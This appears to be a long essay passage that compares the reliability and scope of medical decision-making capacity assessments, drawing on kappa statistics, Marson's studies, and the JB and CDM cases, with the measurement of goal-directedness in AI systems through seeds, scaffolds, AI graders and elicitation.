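A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", those up to 0.60 "moderate" and those up to 0.80 "substantial". The low kappa here reflects a disagreement that matters to patients. At least one doctor found 40 of them incapable, but both agreed on only 15 of those.

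Kappa also depends on how common incapacity is. Suppose each doctor is right about 90% of patients, capable or not, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of patients, however many lack capacity. If half the patients lack capacity, kappa is 0.64. If only 5% do, each doctor will find 14% of patients incapable, chance alone will produce 76% agreement, and kappa falls to 0.25.

This can look like a defect in kappa, since the doctors are equally skilled in both hospitals, and in extreme cases the results are strange. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates software for extracting legal reasoning, reports two sets of ratings that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. Kappa was still −0.11, because nearly all the ratings fell in one category. For the same reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out and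 reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently. For the table above, PABAK is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.58.

But the drop from 0.64 to 0.25 is also informative. In the hospital where incapacity is rare, about two thirds of the patients whom a doctor finds incapable are in fact capable, and a second doctor would confirm only 36% of such findings. A patient about to lose a right would want to know that. It is safest to publish the whole table, so that readers can calculate any of these figures.

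### Doctors judging the same patients

Marson and colleagues (1997), in *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*, videotaped a standardised consent interview with 16 healthy older people and 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. Five physicians experienced in assessing dementia patients watched every tape without knowing the diagnosis and judged each person competent or incompetent. They agreed 98% of the time about the healthy people but only 56% of the time about the patients, compared with about 50% if they had tossed coins. Kappa for the patients was 0.14, not significantly different from chance, and seven of the ten pairs of physicians differed significantly in their verdicts.

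The reported kappa for the healthy group was 1.00, which is odd because a kappa of 1 requires complete agreement and agreement was 98%. Doctors mostly use the test on people they already have doubts about, so near-unanimity about healthy people is weak evidence of its reliability. Pooling all 45 people into one figure would have made the physicians look much more reliable than they were outside the healthy group.

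A second experiment, reported in *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (Marson and colleagues, 2000), tested whether explicit legal standards would help physicians agree. Ten healthy people and 21 patients with Alzheimer's disease each discussed two invented cases on tape, one about a tumour and one about a heart condition. Five physicians separately judged every tape under five legal standards, then gave their own overall verdict on competency. For the patients, the physicians agreed most often (84%) on whether the person had made a choice and least often (67%) on whether the person appreciated its consequences. Kappa was 0.57 for understanding, 0.39 for giving rational reasons and 0.48 for the overall verdict.

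Marson and colleagues attribute the improvement on the earlier 0.14 to the legal standards, which is plausible, but the patients also differed. All the patients in the first experiment had mild disease, whereas 11 of the 21 in the second had moderate disease, and doctors agree more easily about someone who is clearly impaired. Asking the same physicians to judge the same tapes with and without the standards would have separated the two explanations.

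A much larger study produced similar figures. Five experienced psychiatrists judged 555 videotaped interviews with 188 people who had Alzheimer's disease. The interviews covered three decisions: appointing someone to make research decisions for them, joining a drug trial, and joining a trial of brain surgery. Kappa for pairs of psychiatrists ranged from 0.17 to 0.64, and for the whole group it was between 0.40 and 0.45 on each decision. Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others. When they judged a case again, they were only moderately consistent with their own earlier judgments, which limits how well they could agree with each other. The researchers add that judging the capacity to consent to research was relatively new to the psychiatrists, so agreement might be better on everyday treatment decisions.

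In practice, however, doctors hold their own interviews instead of watching the same tape. In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, five Italian specialists (a psychiatrist, a forensic psychiatrist, a geriatrician, an anaesthetist and a medico-legal doctor) each interviewed 34 outpatients with schizophrenia, without a set format, and rated each of the four abilities from 0 to 100. Correlations between pairs of specialists ranged from −0.01 to 0.65. The forensic psychiatrist and the medico-legal doctor, whose professions are closest to the courts, had the lowest correlation on three of the four abilities.

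These figures probably understate how well the specialists could agree, because each specialist simulated a decision from their own field. A patient may reason well about an anaesthetic and badly about antipsychotic drugs, so two doctors who disagree could both be right. But correlation can also overstate agreement. If one doctor rated every patient 30 points below another, their ratings would correlate perfectly, even though they might reach opposite verdicts on many patients.

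### The same scores and different verdicts

Assessors agree far more when they use structured interviews. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013), three psychiatrists scored 39 inpatients on the four scales of the MacCAT-T. Their intraclass correlations, which show how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between patients, ranged from 0.96 for expressing a choice to 1 for appreciation. In *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, trained psychiatrists who interviewed patients jointly reached a kappa above 0.946 on the same tool and on a related tool for assessing fitness to stand trial.

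In the Greek study, each of the three psychiatrists interviewed 13 patients and scored recordings of the other 26, so their agreement was about how to score the same conversation. They might have agreed less if each had interviewed the patients separately, since one interviewer may explain the treatment more clearly or draw out a quiet patient. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the same effect in essay marking, where agreement between two markers usually looks high because both read the same essay. That agreement doesn't show how much a student's performance changes from one essay question to another.

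More importantly, the Greek psychiatrists didn't decide whether anyone had capacity. Bilanakis and colleagues used no cut-off, because the tool has none, and they left the full clinical judgement out of their study. Two doctors can agree on every score and still reach different verdicts if they require different levels of ability. Suppose they rank 100 patients in the same order, but one finds the top 70 capable and the other only the top 40. They disagree about 30 patients, which gives a kappa of 0.44. The five psychiatrists' kappa for the 555 tapes was about the same, so differences in strictness alone could produce agreement that poor, although those psychiatrists certainly differed in other ways too.

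For *Difficult Capacity Cases*, Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 experienced psychiatrists who work in general hospitals in England, Scotland and New Zealand, and collected 73 cases that the psychiatrists had found hard to judge. Several of the psychiatrists require more ability when the decision is riskier. The psychiatrists also disagreed about whether psychological denial can remove capacity when nothing is wrong with the patient's brain.

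Some verdicts depended on evidence from outside the interview. An elderly man refused painkillers on religious grounds, which raised the question of whether he had a psychotic illness. The psychiatrist learned that he had been devout all his life and invited a priest, who confirmed that the refusal was in keeping with his faith. The patient was found to have capacity. A colleague who heard the same answers but did not call the priest might have decided differently.

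The courts have not settled these questions for doctors. Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021), in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, began by noting that there is no agreed understanding of how to apply the legal criteria. They examined 131 published judgments from England and Wales and sorted the reasons for finding capacity or incapacity into nine categories, although the statutory test has only four parts. Expert witnesses add to the variation. *The Use of Neuroscience and Psychological Measurement in England's Court of Protection* found that they measure mental functions in non-standardised ways, which risks lowering the quality of the court's decisions.

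Doctors can agree on verdicts as well as scores. Bilanakis and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies of psychiatric patients, in which the median kappa was 0.81 when assessors used an instrument to help them decide about capacity. Structure evidently helps, but how much it would help in an ordinary clinic is less certain. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, on the related task of judging how much a claimant can still work, contrasts its own realistic design with laboratory-like studies, in which experienced interviewers practise together for long periods and score highly standardised recordings. Those studies yield high agreement but don't resemble real assessments. A follow-up, *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, concludes that reliability depends on the purpose, the people assessed and the setting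 as well as the instrument.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Low agreement limits accuracy. If there is a right answer for each patient, the two doctors in the first table made at least 25 mistakes between them, one for each patient they disagreed about. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because assessors can make the same mistake. If hospitals went back to a status test and found every patient with "dementia" in their notes incapable, two clerks could apply it with a kappa of 1. The test would be more reliable than any in this section but would still take rights away from people who can decide for themselves. A test's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is meant to measure, therefore needs separate evidence.

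That evidence is hard to get for capacity because no blood test or brain scan can show which assessor was right. Researchers often treat expert judgement as the standard, but Marson and colleagues concluded from their 1997 experiment that physicians' judgement was not a gold standard for assessing capacity in patients with dementia.

AI systems that assess capacity show the same gap between consistency and accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on written summaries of 234 Turkish court cases. The models had to choose between several kinds of guardianship, a legal adviser, and no measure, and the paper compared their answers with the recommendations of three-specialist medical boards. In a repeat test about a month later, each model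 gave the same answer as before in 94 to 97% of cases (kappa 0.87 to 0.95). Agreement with the boards was lower (kappa 0.60 to 0.73).

The models got only about 30% of cases right in one category, a form of guardianship that people can request because of old age, disability or serious illness. They usually recommended full guardianship on grounds of mental disorder instead, which is a much more serious interference. This was partly because the case summaries didn't mention whether the person had asked for guardianship, but whatever the cause, running the models a third time would have produced the same mistake.

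### What counts as a rater when the subject is a machine

Researchers can get different results from a formula such as MEG, even though the same inputs always give the same number. They have to make choices before they can calculate anything, and different choices can change the result, much as a different doctor can change the result of a capacity assessment. The table lists the main choices.

| What differs between two tests of an AI system | Nearest equivalent in a capacity assessment |
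| --- | --- |
| The random seed, which determines the random choices in a run | The same doctor interviews the patient again |
| The wording of the instructions | Another doctor explains the treatment in other words |
| The software around the model, such as its tools | The patient has different aids, such as written notes |
| The goal that the researcher tests for | Doctors differ on which facts the patient must grasp |
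| The person or AI model that grades the result | Another doctor scores the same recording |

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary by chance. They ran three models on a standard set of 500 tasks that involve fixing faults in real software projects. Each model attempted the whole set ten times under each of four conditions, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst scores from ten identical repetitions differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero did not make the repetitions identical, because the computers that run the models introduce tiny differences. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of the text and then follow different strategies.

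A difference of a few points may matter little in an average over 500 tasks, but results on single tasks vary far more. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and only 15.5% every time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense claim task and 0.10 on another. An assessor who saw only one of these runs would have badly misjudged the other.

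Not every test is so noisy. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, gives results for three runs on each benchmark, and scores on almost 90% of the benchmarks varied by less than a point. The noisiest benchmarks tended to be small. On one with 100 questions, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 4.2 points. Tests of goal-directedness are often smaller still. Everitt and colleagues, for example, used 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. If a model did something, such as fetching a useless key, in half of all runs, an estimate of that rate from 30 runs would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

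The choice of software can affect a model's score much more than the seed does. Bjarnason and colleagues gave each model two scaffolds, which are programs that pass the model's commands to a computer and return the results. With one, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%. With the other, they solved 34.9% and 34.4%. A laboratory that used only the first scaffold would conclude that Devstral-2 is twice as good, while one that used only the second would find the models about equal. Neither would discover the discrepancy by repeating its own experiment ten times. These scores measure ability, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues tested models without a scaffold of this kind, so their experiment doesn't show whether the choice of scaffold affects measured goal-directedness.

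The evidence on how much prompt wording affects results is mixed. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, cites a replication of 37 annotation tasks by Baumann and colleagues (2025), in which about 31% of hypothesis tests led to incorrect conclusions depending on the model and prompt. But *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three common prompt styles and found that they accounted for little of the variation compared with other sources. Everitt and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash built worse towers when they told it not to bother, but that instruction changes the task. Reliability concerns wordings that any two careful researchers would both accept, and they would avoid this one.

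Choosing which goal to test for has no real counterpart in medical capacity assessments, and the choice can completely change the result. The mouse that usually goes to the cheese gets no score if the proposed goal is being on the left. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by assigning the goal. Researchers trying to discover a system's goal can't do that, and two of them may propose different goals after reading the same logs.

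Even small decisions in the analysis can affect the findings. When Everitt and colleagues ranked the models by how often each model measured a single block, the median gave roughly the same order as the main score. The mean did so much less clearly, because the weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and kept repeating the command. The researchers had a good reason to choose the median, but another team could have chosen the mean and reported weaker support for the same idea.

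### Human and AI graders

Some proposed tests of agency, such as the Functional Intentionality Test and Wolfson's assessment, depend on ratings instead of a formula, and the raters could disagree as psychiatrists do. Researchers with thousands of transcripts to read would probably give much of the work to other AI models, as many evaluators already do.

On some material, an AI grader can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), an evaluation of automatically written literature surveys, agreement (kappa) was 0.65 between the AI grader and human experts and 0.70 between pairs of experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported raw agreement with experts, with a median of 83% (range 66 to 96%). In one study, the grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. The figure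 for matching at least one expert overstates agreement, because the more the experts disagree, the easier it is to match one of them.

The closest comparison to a clinical judgement is in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026). Three AI models graded chatbots' replies to users with symptoms of psychosis on seven criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion. Agreement with the human consensus (kappa) was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, but on individual criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A grader with good overall agreement can therefore still agree poorly with humans on a particular criterion.

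In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI graders with about 541,000 judgements. On a popular set of comparisons between chatbot answers, a grader that matched human experts 85% of the time had a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance, which is the explanation they give, can't account for the whole gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70. The 85% figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, so some of the gap probably comes from graders that handle ties badly.

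More importantly, Norman and colleagues found that graders can be consistent and still biased. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, with reliability above 0.95, yet both were biased by the order of the answers. When shown every pair in both orders, Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased grader. Good performance on one kind of material also didn't carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on the chatbot comparisons but twentieth on a set of questions with objectively correct answers.

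### A reliability study for an agency test

Running the same test more often would not fix these problems. Kishore demonstrates this with generalizability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in scores among its sources. In his example, which is simulated so that the correct answer is known in advance, three AI models grade 120 pieces of writing, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each. Any one model with one wording appears very reliable, because its five runs agree with each other at about 0.93. But if the score has to hold for other acceptable models and wordings, its reliability is 0.74. Averaging five runs raises this only to 0.78, while averaging four gradings spread over two models and two wordings raises it to 0.88.

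In a test of agency, the AI systems take the place of the pieces of writing. A simplified version of Kishore's formula is

reliability = S / (S + W/w + P/p + E/(w × p × r))

S is the variation between the systems' true average scores. W and P are the variation that arises when some systems do relatively better with particular wordings (W) or particular software (P). E is random variation between runs. The small letters are the numbers of wordings, software set-ups and runs of each combination. In an invented example where S is 1, W is 0.1, P is 0.4 and E is 0.5, a single run has a reliability of 0.50. Ten runs with the same wording and software raise the reliability to 0.65, and ten runs spread over two wordings and five set-ups raise it to 0.85. A pilot study would have to estimate the real values.

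This formula is enough for ranking systems. A yes-or-no verdict also requires the level of the score to be right, so the researcher must count as error anything that raises or lowers all the scores together, such as a lenient wording. In Kishore's example, including this error reduces the reliability of a single grading from 0.74 to 0.67. Researchers also have to decide whether the software around the model is part of what they are testing. If they are testing a finished product, it is, and they should keep it fixed, but a claim about the model inside requires them to vary it.

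The study should concentrate on systems whose status is in doubt and report agreement on them separately. A sample of thermostats and highly capable agents would repeat the mistake of pooling healthy people with patients, since everybody would agree about most of it. Several teams should independently read the logs and propose goals before anyone calculates a score. People and AI models from different developers should then grade the same transcripts, with the order of any comparisons reversed half the time. More than one grader is essential because, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains, the error that comes from a single AI judge cannot be measured from its verdicts under a single prompt. Some graders should also conduct their own tests, which the Greek psychiatrists did not do.

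Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, because three or four are too few to estimate the variation well, and having two experts check that they mean the same thing. Testing twenty systems with six wordings, five software set-ups and four runs of each combination would take 2,400 runs for one task. Everitt and colleagues would ideally measure goal-directedness on hundreds of tasks. Even 100 tasks would require 240,000 runs, four times as many as Bjarnason and colleagues collected, though a pilot study could show where fewer runs would be enough.

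The study would also need some systems whose goals are known, for example because researchers trained them to pursue a particular goal and checked that they do so in new situations. Without these, it could not detect an error that all the graders share. Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making every AI grader reward longer answers. Their average grade still correlated at 0.88 with human grades and passed the usual checks of agreement. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the difference between the AI and human grades with the length of each answer.

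## Why a result holds only for one decision, time and setting

Under the principle of decision-specificity, assessors judge a patient's capacity for one decision at one time, not for the person as a whole. Even a correct finding that every assessor agrees on therefore covers less than it seems to. A man who cannot follow the risks of heart surgery may be able to decide which of his daughters should speak to the surgeon.

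According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a result holds only for one decision, time and setting because letting people choose is valuable, decisions differ in difficulty, and one person's ability varies. A patient may be drowsy after each dose of a drug and clear-headed before the next. Someone with moderate dementia may be more confused in unfamiliar surroundings or with a stranger in the room. A single verdict that a person lacks capacity would prevent them from making choices they could manage when the question is easier or they are having a better day. Doctors used to give such verdicts, and some areas of law still allow them. For example, a court that finds someone unable to manage their affairs may put a guardian in charge of their money, home and much else.

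Capacity can differ greatly between decisions, even within one group of patients. Morena, Lippi and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity to Consent in Healthcare*, cite evidence that about half of people in an acute phase of schizophrenia could consent to taking part in research, but only about a third could consent to treatment. A doctor who used the result for one decision to judge the other would therefore be wrong about at least one patient in six. The gap may arise because patients have to accept that they are ill to weigh up a treatment, but not to understand the plan of a study.

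### The Mini-Mental State Examination

Doctors once used a general test of mental functioning, the Mini-Mental State Examination of 1975, to judge capacity. The examiner asks the patient questions such as where she is, and has her count down from 100 in sevens. The test takes a few minutes and is scored out of 30. It is still popular as a rough check on how disoriented someone is, but specialists now consider it too general for deciding whether a patient can choose a treatment. A patient may get the subtraction wrong and still know that she doesn't want to lose her leg. The woman who expected her gangrenous feet to heal might have got a reasonable score, because the test doesn't cover a patient's understanding of her illness.

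*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients* compared the test with a psychiatric assessment of 157 patients on medical wards. It reports that 16 of the 24 patients whose scores indicated cognitive impairment could consent. The rest of this table follows from other figures in the study.

| | Capable | Not capable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score indicates impairment | 16 | 8 | 24 |
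| Score does not | 127 | 6 | 133 |
| Total | 143 | 14 | 157 |

A hospital that relied on the score would have wrongly judged 16 patients unable to decide and missed six of the 14 who lacked capacity. The score is still evidence, because a poor one raised the probability that a patient lacked capacity from 9% to 33%. A poor score therefore justifies a proper assessment but can't replace one. *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011) concludes that the test is useful only when the score is extreme.

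The law and the specialists have gone further than many hospital staff in treating capacity as specific to one decision. *Assessing Older Adults' Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living* (Usher and Stapleton, 2022) reports on eight focus groups with 52 Irish occupational therapists. The therapists said that colleagues used "cognition" and "capacity" interchangeably and treated a poor cognitive score as proof that a patient lacked capacity. One said people talk about capacity as "this big global concept, you've got it or you don't", and doubted ever having had a client who was found capable of one decision and not another. Staff also confused the ability to do a task with the ability to make decisions about it. For example, a man who cannot manage his tablets may still be able to decide who should help him with them.

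These are therapists' accounts of their colleagues, so they don't show how common the mistake is, but they do suggest why it persists. Staff usually questioned an older person's capacity when the person disagreed with the family or the team, and seldom when the person went along with the plan. Most assessments took place in hospital, sometimes at the bedside behind a curtain with other patients listening. The therapists thought people would do better at home. Some also said that the lack of home care affected the assessment, because a choice to go home looks riskier, and so raises more doubts, when nobody is available to visit.

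### How the decision is described

An assessor has to specify the decision being tested, and whether the person is found to have capacity can depend on how that decision is worded. The leading English example concerns JB, a 38-year-old autistic man with brain damage from epilepsy, who badly wanted a sexual partner. He understood how sex works, that it can lead to pregnancy or infection, and that he could refuse it, but not that a partner also has to consent and may change her mind partway through.

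In 2019 a judge considered whether JB could *consent to* sexual relations and found that he could. The following year the Court of Appeal considered whether he could decide to *engage in* them. Describing the decision this way makes the other person's consent part of the information he has to understand. Although JB had not changed, the court set aside the original finding and declared that there was reason to believe he lacked capacity. Lord Stephens (2021), in *A Local Authority v JB*, upheld the new description for a unanimous Supreme Court, and the final finding was left to the original judge.

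Stephens favoured "engage in" mainly because it fits the choice JB faced, which was whether to start sexual relations, not whether to accept somebody else's proposal. The foreseeable consequences that a person must understand include consequences for others. JB's barrister objected that protecting the public is the job of the criminal law, and that people like JB would be set up to fail because the law of consent is so complicated. Stephens replied that JB needed to understand only that the other person must be able to consent and must consent throughout. Nobody may require him to analyse this more finely than other adults do.

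That answers the objection about complexity. The objection about protecting the public is harder to dismiss, because nobody else can consent to sex on JB's behalf, so a finding of incapacity would rule out all sexual relations for him. But it is hard to see how anyone could describe a decision to have sex with another person without including that person.

Sometimes a narrower description of the decision is right. Stephens notes that if one member of a long-standing couple develops dementia, the question may be about sex with that partner only. The risk of infection may then be irrelevant. It may also be possible to help the person understand how that partner responds, even if they could never understand the responses of many imaginary partners. So a person could fail under the general description and pass under the specific one, and both results would be correct.

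Researchers choosing which goal to test a system for face a similar problem, but in court the parties can argue about the description of the decision before the judge applies it.

### Decisions that recur every day

Some decisions have to be made repeatedly. A 64-year-old woman known as CDM had diabetes and a personality disorder. Her emotions often overwhelmed her, and when they did, she could not weigh information. Every day she had to decide what to eat, whether to let nurses test her blood, whether to accept insulin and, when the readings were bad, whether to go to hospital. In October 2018 she had been vomiting for two days and was barely responsive. The day before, an ambulance crew had left her at her care home because they judged her capable of refusing to go to hospital.

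According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity*, a judge initially ruled that year that her capacity fluctuated, and that she had it when making appropriate decisions but lacked it "when making manifestly inappropriate decisions". This is an outcome test, which the Mental Capacity Act was supposed to exclude. It would also have been useless to the ambulance crew, who needed to know whether they had to respect a choice they already thought was terrible.

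In *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM* (2019), Mr Justice Newton replaced the earlier ruling. He accepted the experts' view that managing diabetes is one "macro-decision" because each choice depends on the others. For example, whether to eat a carrot depends on what one has already eaten and will eat later. CDM did not understand which foods raised or lowered her blood sugar, and could not judge when she was close to death. He therefore found that she lacked capacity to manage her diabetes as a whole, so it no longer mattered whether her capacity fluctuated for single choices.

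Alison Beck, the psychologist in the case, questioned the alternative by asking whether a woman who handles nine tenths of the small decisions properly can manage her diabetes. If the decisions fall into four groups and she has an independent 90% chance of coping with each, she will cope with all four only 66% of the time. The figure would be higher if her bad moments affected all four groups at once, but it could not exceed 90%.

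CDM's lawyers proposed assessing her capacity separately for diet, blood tests, ordinary treatment and life-saving treatment. They warned that a single verdict could take away choices she was able to make. This criticism of the argument that the decisions are interdependent seems fair, because the argument applies to everyone with diabetes, including people who manage it badly and have every right to. A better reason for the ruling is that nobody could reliably tell when CDM was overwhelmed. Beck thought she might be overwhelmed even when she seemed calm. Separate assessments would have left nurses and ambulance crews to guess. Newton also limited his conclusion to her circumstances, and said that each treatment for cancer, for instance, has to be considered in its own context.

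Judges have dealt in different ways with other patients whose condition fluctuates. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *'Stitch,' capacity and complexity* describes a judge who declared in advance that a person had capacity except during periodic "meltdowns". In another case, a man coped well within his care package, but anxiety could overcome him without warning. The judge took a "longitudinal" view and found that he lacked capacity throughout, though the usual rules about his best interests still applied.

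The longitudinal view is easier for staff to apply, but it fits awkwardly with the Act's test of whether someone can decide "at the material time". The barrister David Lock, in *Fluctuating capacity, the “longitudinal approach” and practical dilemmas*, questions whether the two are consistent. Courts are still dealing with the problem, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Anticipating the reasonableness of responses* refers to a "near-continuous stream" of cases about applying a time-specific law to real life.

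### Help for a patient and elicitation from a model

The Act requires that people be helped to decide. According to Stephens, a challenge to someone's capacity fails if the challenger cannot show that others have taken all practicable steps to help. That help can last for years. In JB's case the local authority engaged a psychologist to work with him on consent and his attitudes towards women.

Mr Justice Cobb (2025), in *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor*, describes an even longer effort with a 31-year-old woman who had a mild intellectual disability and chose to be called Stitch in the judgment. When her case began in 2019, she had little ability to assert her own needs. An occupational therapist and a psychologist worked with her, and by 2021 the professionals accepted that she could decide where to live and what care to receive. By June 2023 they thought she could also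 make decisions about contact with others and internet use.

Evaluators of AI systems make a similar effort, called elicitation, to bring out a system's best performance. They may rewrite the instructions, supply tools, allow several attempts or train the model further on the task. The reasoning, as in the Act, is that a failure is weak evidence of inability if nobody has tried hard to prevent it. For example, a model that succeeds on one attempt in five will fail a single attempt 80% of the time, but ten independent attempts in a row only 11% of the time.

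Doctors and AI testers have different purposes. A doctor has a duty to help the patient, who may keep the right to decide as a result. Elicitation serves the tester, who may want to know whether a model could help someone attack a computer network so that the model can be restricted. Stopping early doesn't wrong the model, but the tester may then release something dangerous. The patient also keeps what she learns and may refuse to take part. Extra training, by contrast, can leave the tester with a changed copy of the model, which the developer never releases and which may be a poor guide to the original.

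Elicitation is also better suited to measuring an ability, such as capacity, than a propensity, such as goal-directedness. If a researcher urges a model to "really go for it" and it builds taller towers, she has changed the propensity, or at least the conditions under which it shows. She should encourage the model as much as she can when measuring ability, but use the instructions it will normally get when measuring how it normally behaves.

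In Stitch's case, one judge set a limit on the help that can count towards capacity. Soon after the 2023 ruling, once the restrictions around her had gone, staff became worried about her decisions again. Her barrister proposed that the court find her capable as long as a compulsory support plan stayed in place. According to the extracts in Mental Capacity Law and Policy, the judge refused because she was not deciding for herself if she could decide only while others contained her, and because compulsory restrictions were not the kind of help that the Act requires. He found that she lacked capacity in every area still in dispute, but left room for review if education about sex and consent helped her.

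### From some tasks to agency in general

Anyone who wants to call an AI system an agent on the strength of a test has to get from a few results to a general conclusion. The inference needs roughly these steps:

1. The system scored well on certain tasks.
2. The score reflects how strongly it pursued a goal, not merely how able it is.
3. It would do similarly well on other kinds of task.
4. It would do so at other times and in other settings.
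5. A system that pursues goals across tasks, times and settings is an agent in general.

That the score reflects the pursuit of a goal is plausible for the block experiment, provided the models really did their best on the separate ability tests. The move to other kinds of task is much shakier. The four block tasks are much alike, and extra tasks add little when they resemble each other. If scores on n tasks depart from a system's general level in similar ways, with a correlation of r between any two tasks, they are worth only

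n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent tasks. With four tasks and an invented correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.2. Even within the block experiment, several models did perfectly on one task but not on others, a little like the patients who could consent to research and not to treatment.

The setting also matters, as Bjarnason and colleagues found when they switched scaffolds. A frozen model's behaviour varies chiefly with its instructions, its tools, the conversation so far and chance, rather than with tiredness or fever as a patient's can. A researcher can change these deliberately, whereas a doctor has to wait for the patient to improve. But there is no complete list of the situations a model may meet, and good results in a thousand of them don't guarantee a good result in the next.

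Even if a system passed everywhere, it would not necessarily be an agent in any rich sense. Each test checks whether the system pursues a goal that somebody gives it. A chatbot could pursue a hundred such goals, one per conversation, and have nothing that connects them or decides between them. Beck made a related point about CDM, whose individual decisions needed to be coherent over time. To test for this coherence, researchers would have to give a system several aims that compete for the same time or money and see whether it balances them stably.

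There is nevertheless a serious case for a general trait. The models in the block experiment ranked in a similar order on all four tasks, as one would expect if some are more goal-directed in general. There is also a conceptual argument from Dennett, for whom attributing a goal to a system is worthwhile because it predicts what the system will do in new circumstances. An apparent goal that never carried over to anything new would be better described as a habit.

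Medicine also still uses general traits. Some patients are so badly impaired that they can make almost none of their own medical decisions, and an extreme score on the Mini-Mental State Examination is informative. Stephens accepts that courts, too, will ordinarily assess capacity for sexual relations in general, because assessing it separately for every possible partner would be impracticable and very intrusive.

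But models can rank in the same order on different tasks even when their scores differ greatly between tasks. Suppose one model scores 0.9 on blocks and 0.4 on writing reports, and another scores 0.7 and 0.2. The first model does better on both tests, but with a pass mark of 0.5, both models pass the blocks test and fail the writing test. The developers of the better models may also have trained them more on long tasks of every kind, which could also explain the stable order. And someone granting rights one at a time would need evidence only about the abilities that bear on each right, not evidence of a general trait.

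A general trait of goal-directedness probably exists to some extent. A score for it could help researchers choose which systems to examine more closely, as a cognitive score does for patients on a ward. But it is usually easy to test a model on the actual task, so researchers seldom have a good reason to rely on the general score instead. To find out how much the trait predicts, they could score many systems on one family of tasks and use the results to forecast behaviour on a very different family.

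### What the result is about

A doctor rarely has to wonder who the patient is. With an AI system, "it" can refer to at least four things.

| Unit of assessment | What stays fixed | What can still vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights, the numbers that training produces | The weights | Instructions, tools, software and conversations |
| A version that a developer releases | The weights and the developer's standing instructions | Users' instructions, tools and conversations |
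| A model with its tools and instructions | All of the above, plus the software and the assigned role | What happens in each conversation |
| One conversation | Everything up to that point | Only what comes next |

A researcher can conclude at most that a model's weights are able to support goal-directed behaviour under some conditions. The weights underlie everything the model does, so a verdict on them would have to hold for every conversation they run in. The same weights can run in thousands of conversations at once, as a patient tutor in one and a ruthless negotiator in another, and no test has covered anything like that range.

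A released version is easier to identify, but developers replace versions, and a result for one may not hold for the next. Capacity assessments also go out of date. One of the reports on Stitch was 18 months old when the court heard her case, and this was one of several reasons the judge found the evidence unsatisfactory.

For most practical purposes, the best unit to test is the model together with its tools and instructions, since this is what acts in the world. This choice raises the same question as Stitch's barrister did, because if the surrounding software reminds a model of its goal after every step and restarts it whenever it stops, the persistence may come from the software rather than the model. Cobb reads "a decision for himself" as one that rests on the person's own values and reasoning, without relying on others to make it or materially contribute to it. A notebook in which the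 model records its own plans would probably meet a similar standard, as a patient's written notes do, but a program that supplies the plan would not. Researchers can find out which kind of support a model has by removing one component at a time and repeating the test.

A single conversation is the closest match to the law's "material time". Its instructions and history are all on record, and a goal that the model adopts midway may exist only there. But the conversation may be over within minutes, and each question the examiner asks becomes part of it. The examiner can leave the original undisturbed by copying it and questioning only the copy. The two may differ from the first question onwards, however, so a result for the copy describes the original only as it was when the examiner copied it.

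## Turning a graded ability into a yes-or-no verdict

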